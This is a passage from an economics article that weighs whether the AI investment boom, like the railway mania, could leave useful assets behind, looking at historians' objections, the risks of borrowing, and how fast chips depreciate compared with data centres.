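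Harford put the idea to the historians William Quinn and John Turner, who co-wrote a book on bubbles, and to Odlyzko. All three were less enthusiastic. Quinn said paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its lines centrally. Odlyzko doubted whether the social gains from the 1860s mania outweighed the investors' losses. He also rejected the comparison with AI, because people in the railway age at least understood how trains worked and what they were for.

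Quinn's objection is the stronger one. Morck shows that a mania can be better than too little research, but a government could fund the research directly instead. Morck expects that to go badly because officials tend to reward well-written applications and well-connected firms. The history of the railways doesn't settle which approach is better, since planned networks had drawbacks too.

Morck's argument also fits only part of the AI boom. The high returns he cites are for research, which other firms can copy, but much of the money now goes into data centres that serve paying customers. He also accepts that manias do much more damage when investors borrow. The studies he reviews find that financial crises leave economies 2 to 10% below their previous trend. Quinn told Harford in November 2025 he was comforted that a bubble's collapse has limited effects when banks stay out of it, but AI companies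 have borrowed most of the money described above since then.

The equipment is the weakest part of the case. Chips wear out or become obsolete within years, whereas a railway line can carry trains for a century and engineers could keep upgrading the glass fibre of the 1990s. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, parts of which last seven years and parts up to 40. If a company spends $100 billion in those proportions and writes off the cost evenly, after five years the servers will be worth $11 billion on its books and the data centres between $10 billion and $31 billion. The company will have written off more than half of its spending, possibly almost four-fifths. Chips can even lose their value before anyone switches them on. CoreWeave's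 bonds fell partly because of worries that its chips would be out of date by the time its new data centres opened.

Unlike a half-built railway, chips can be used by somebody else at once. If a data-centre company goes bankrupt, its lenders will want to rent out or sell the chips for whatever they can get. Universities and small developers that couldn't afford computing during the boom might then get it cheaply for a few years. After that, the buildings, power connections and published methods would remain.
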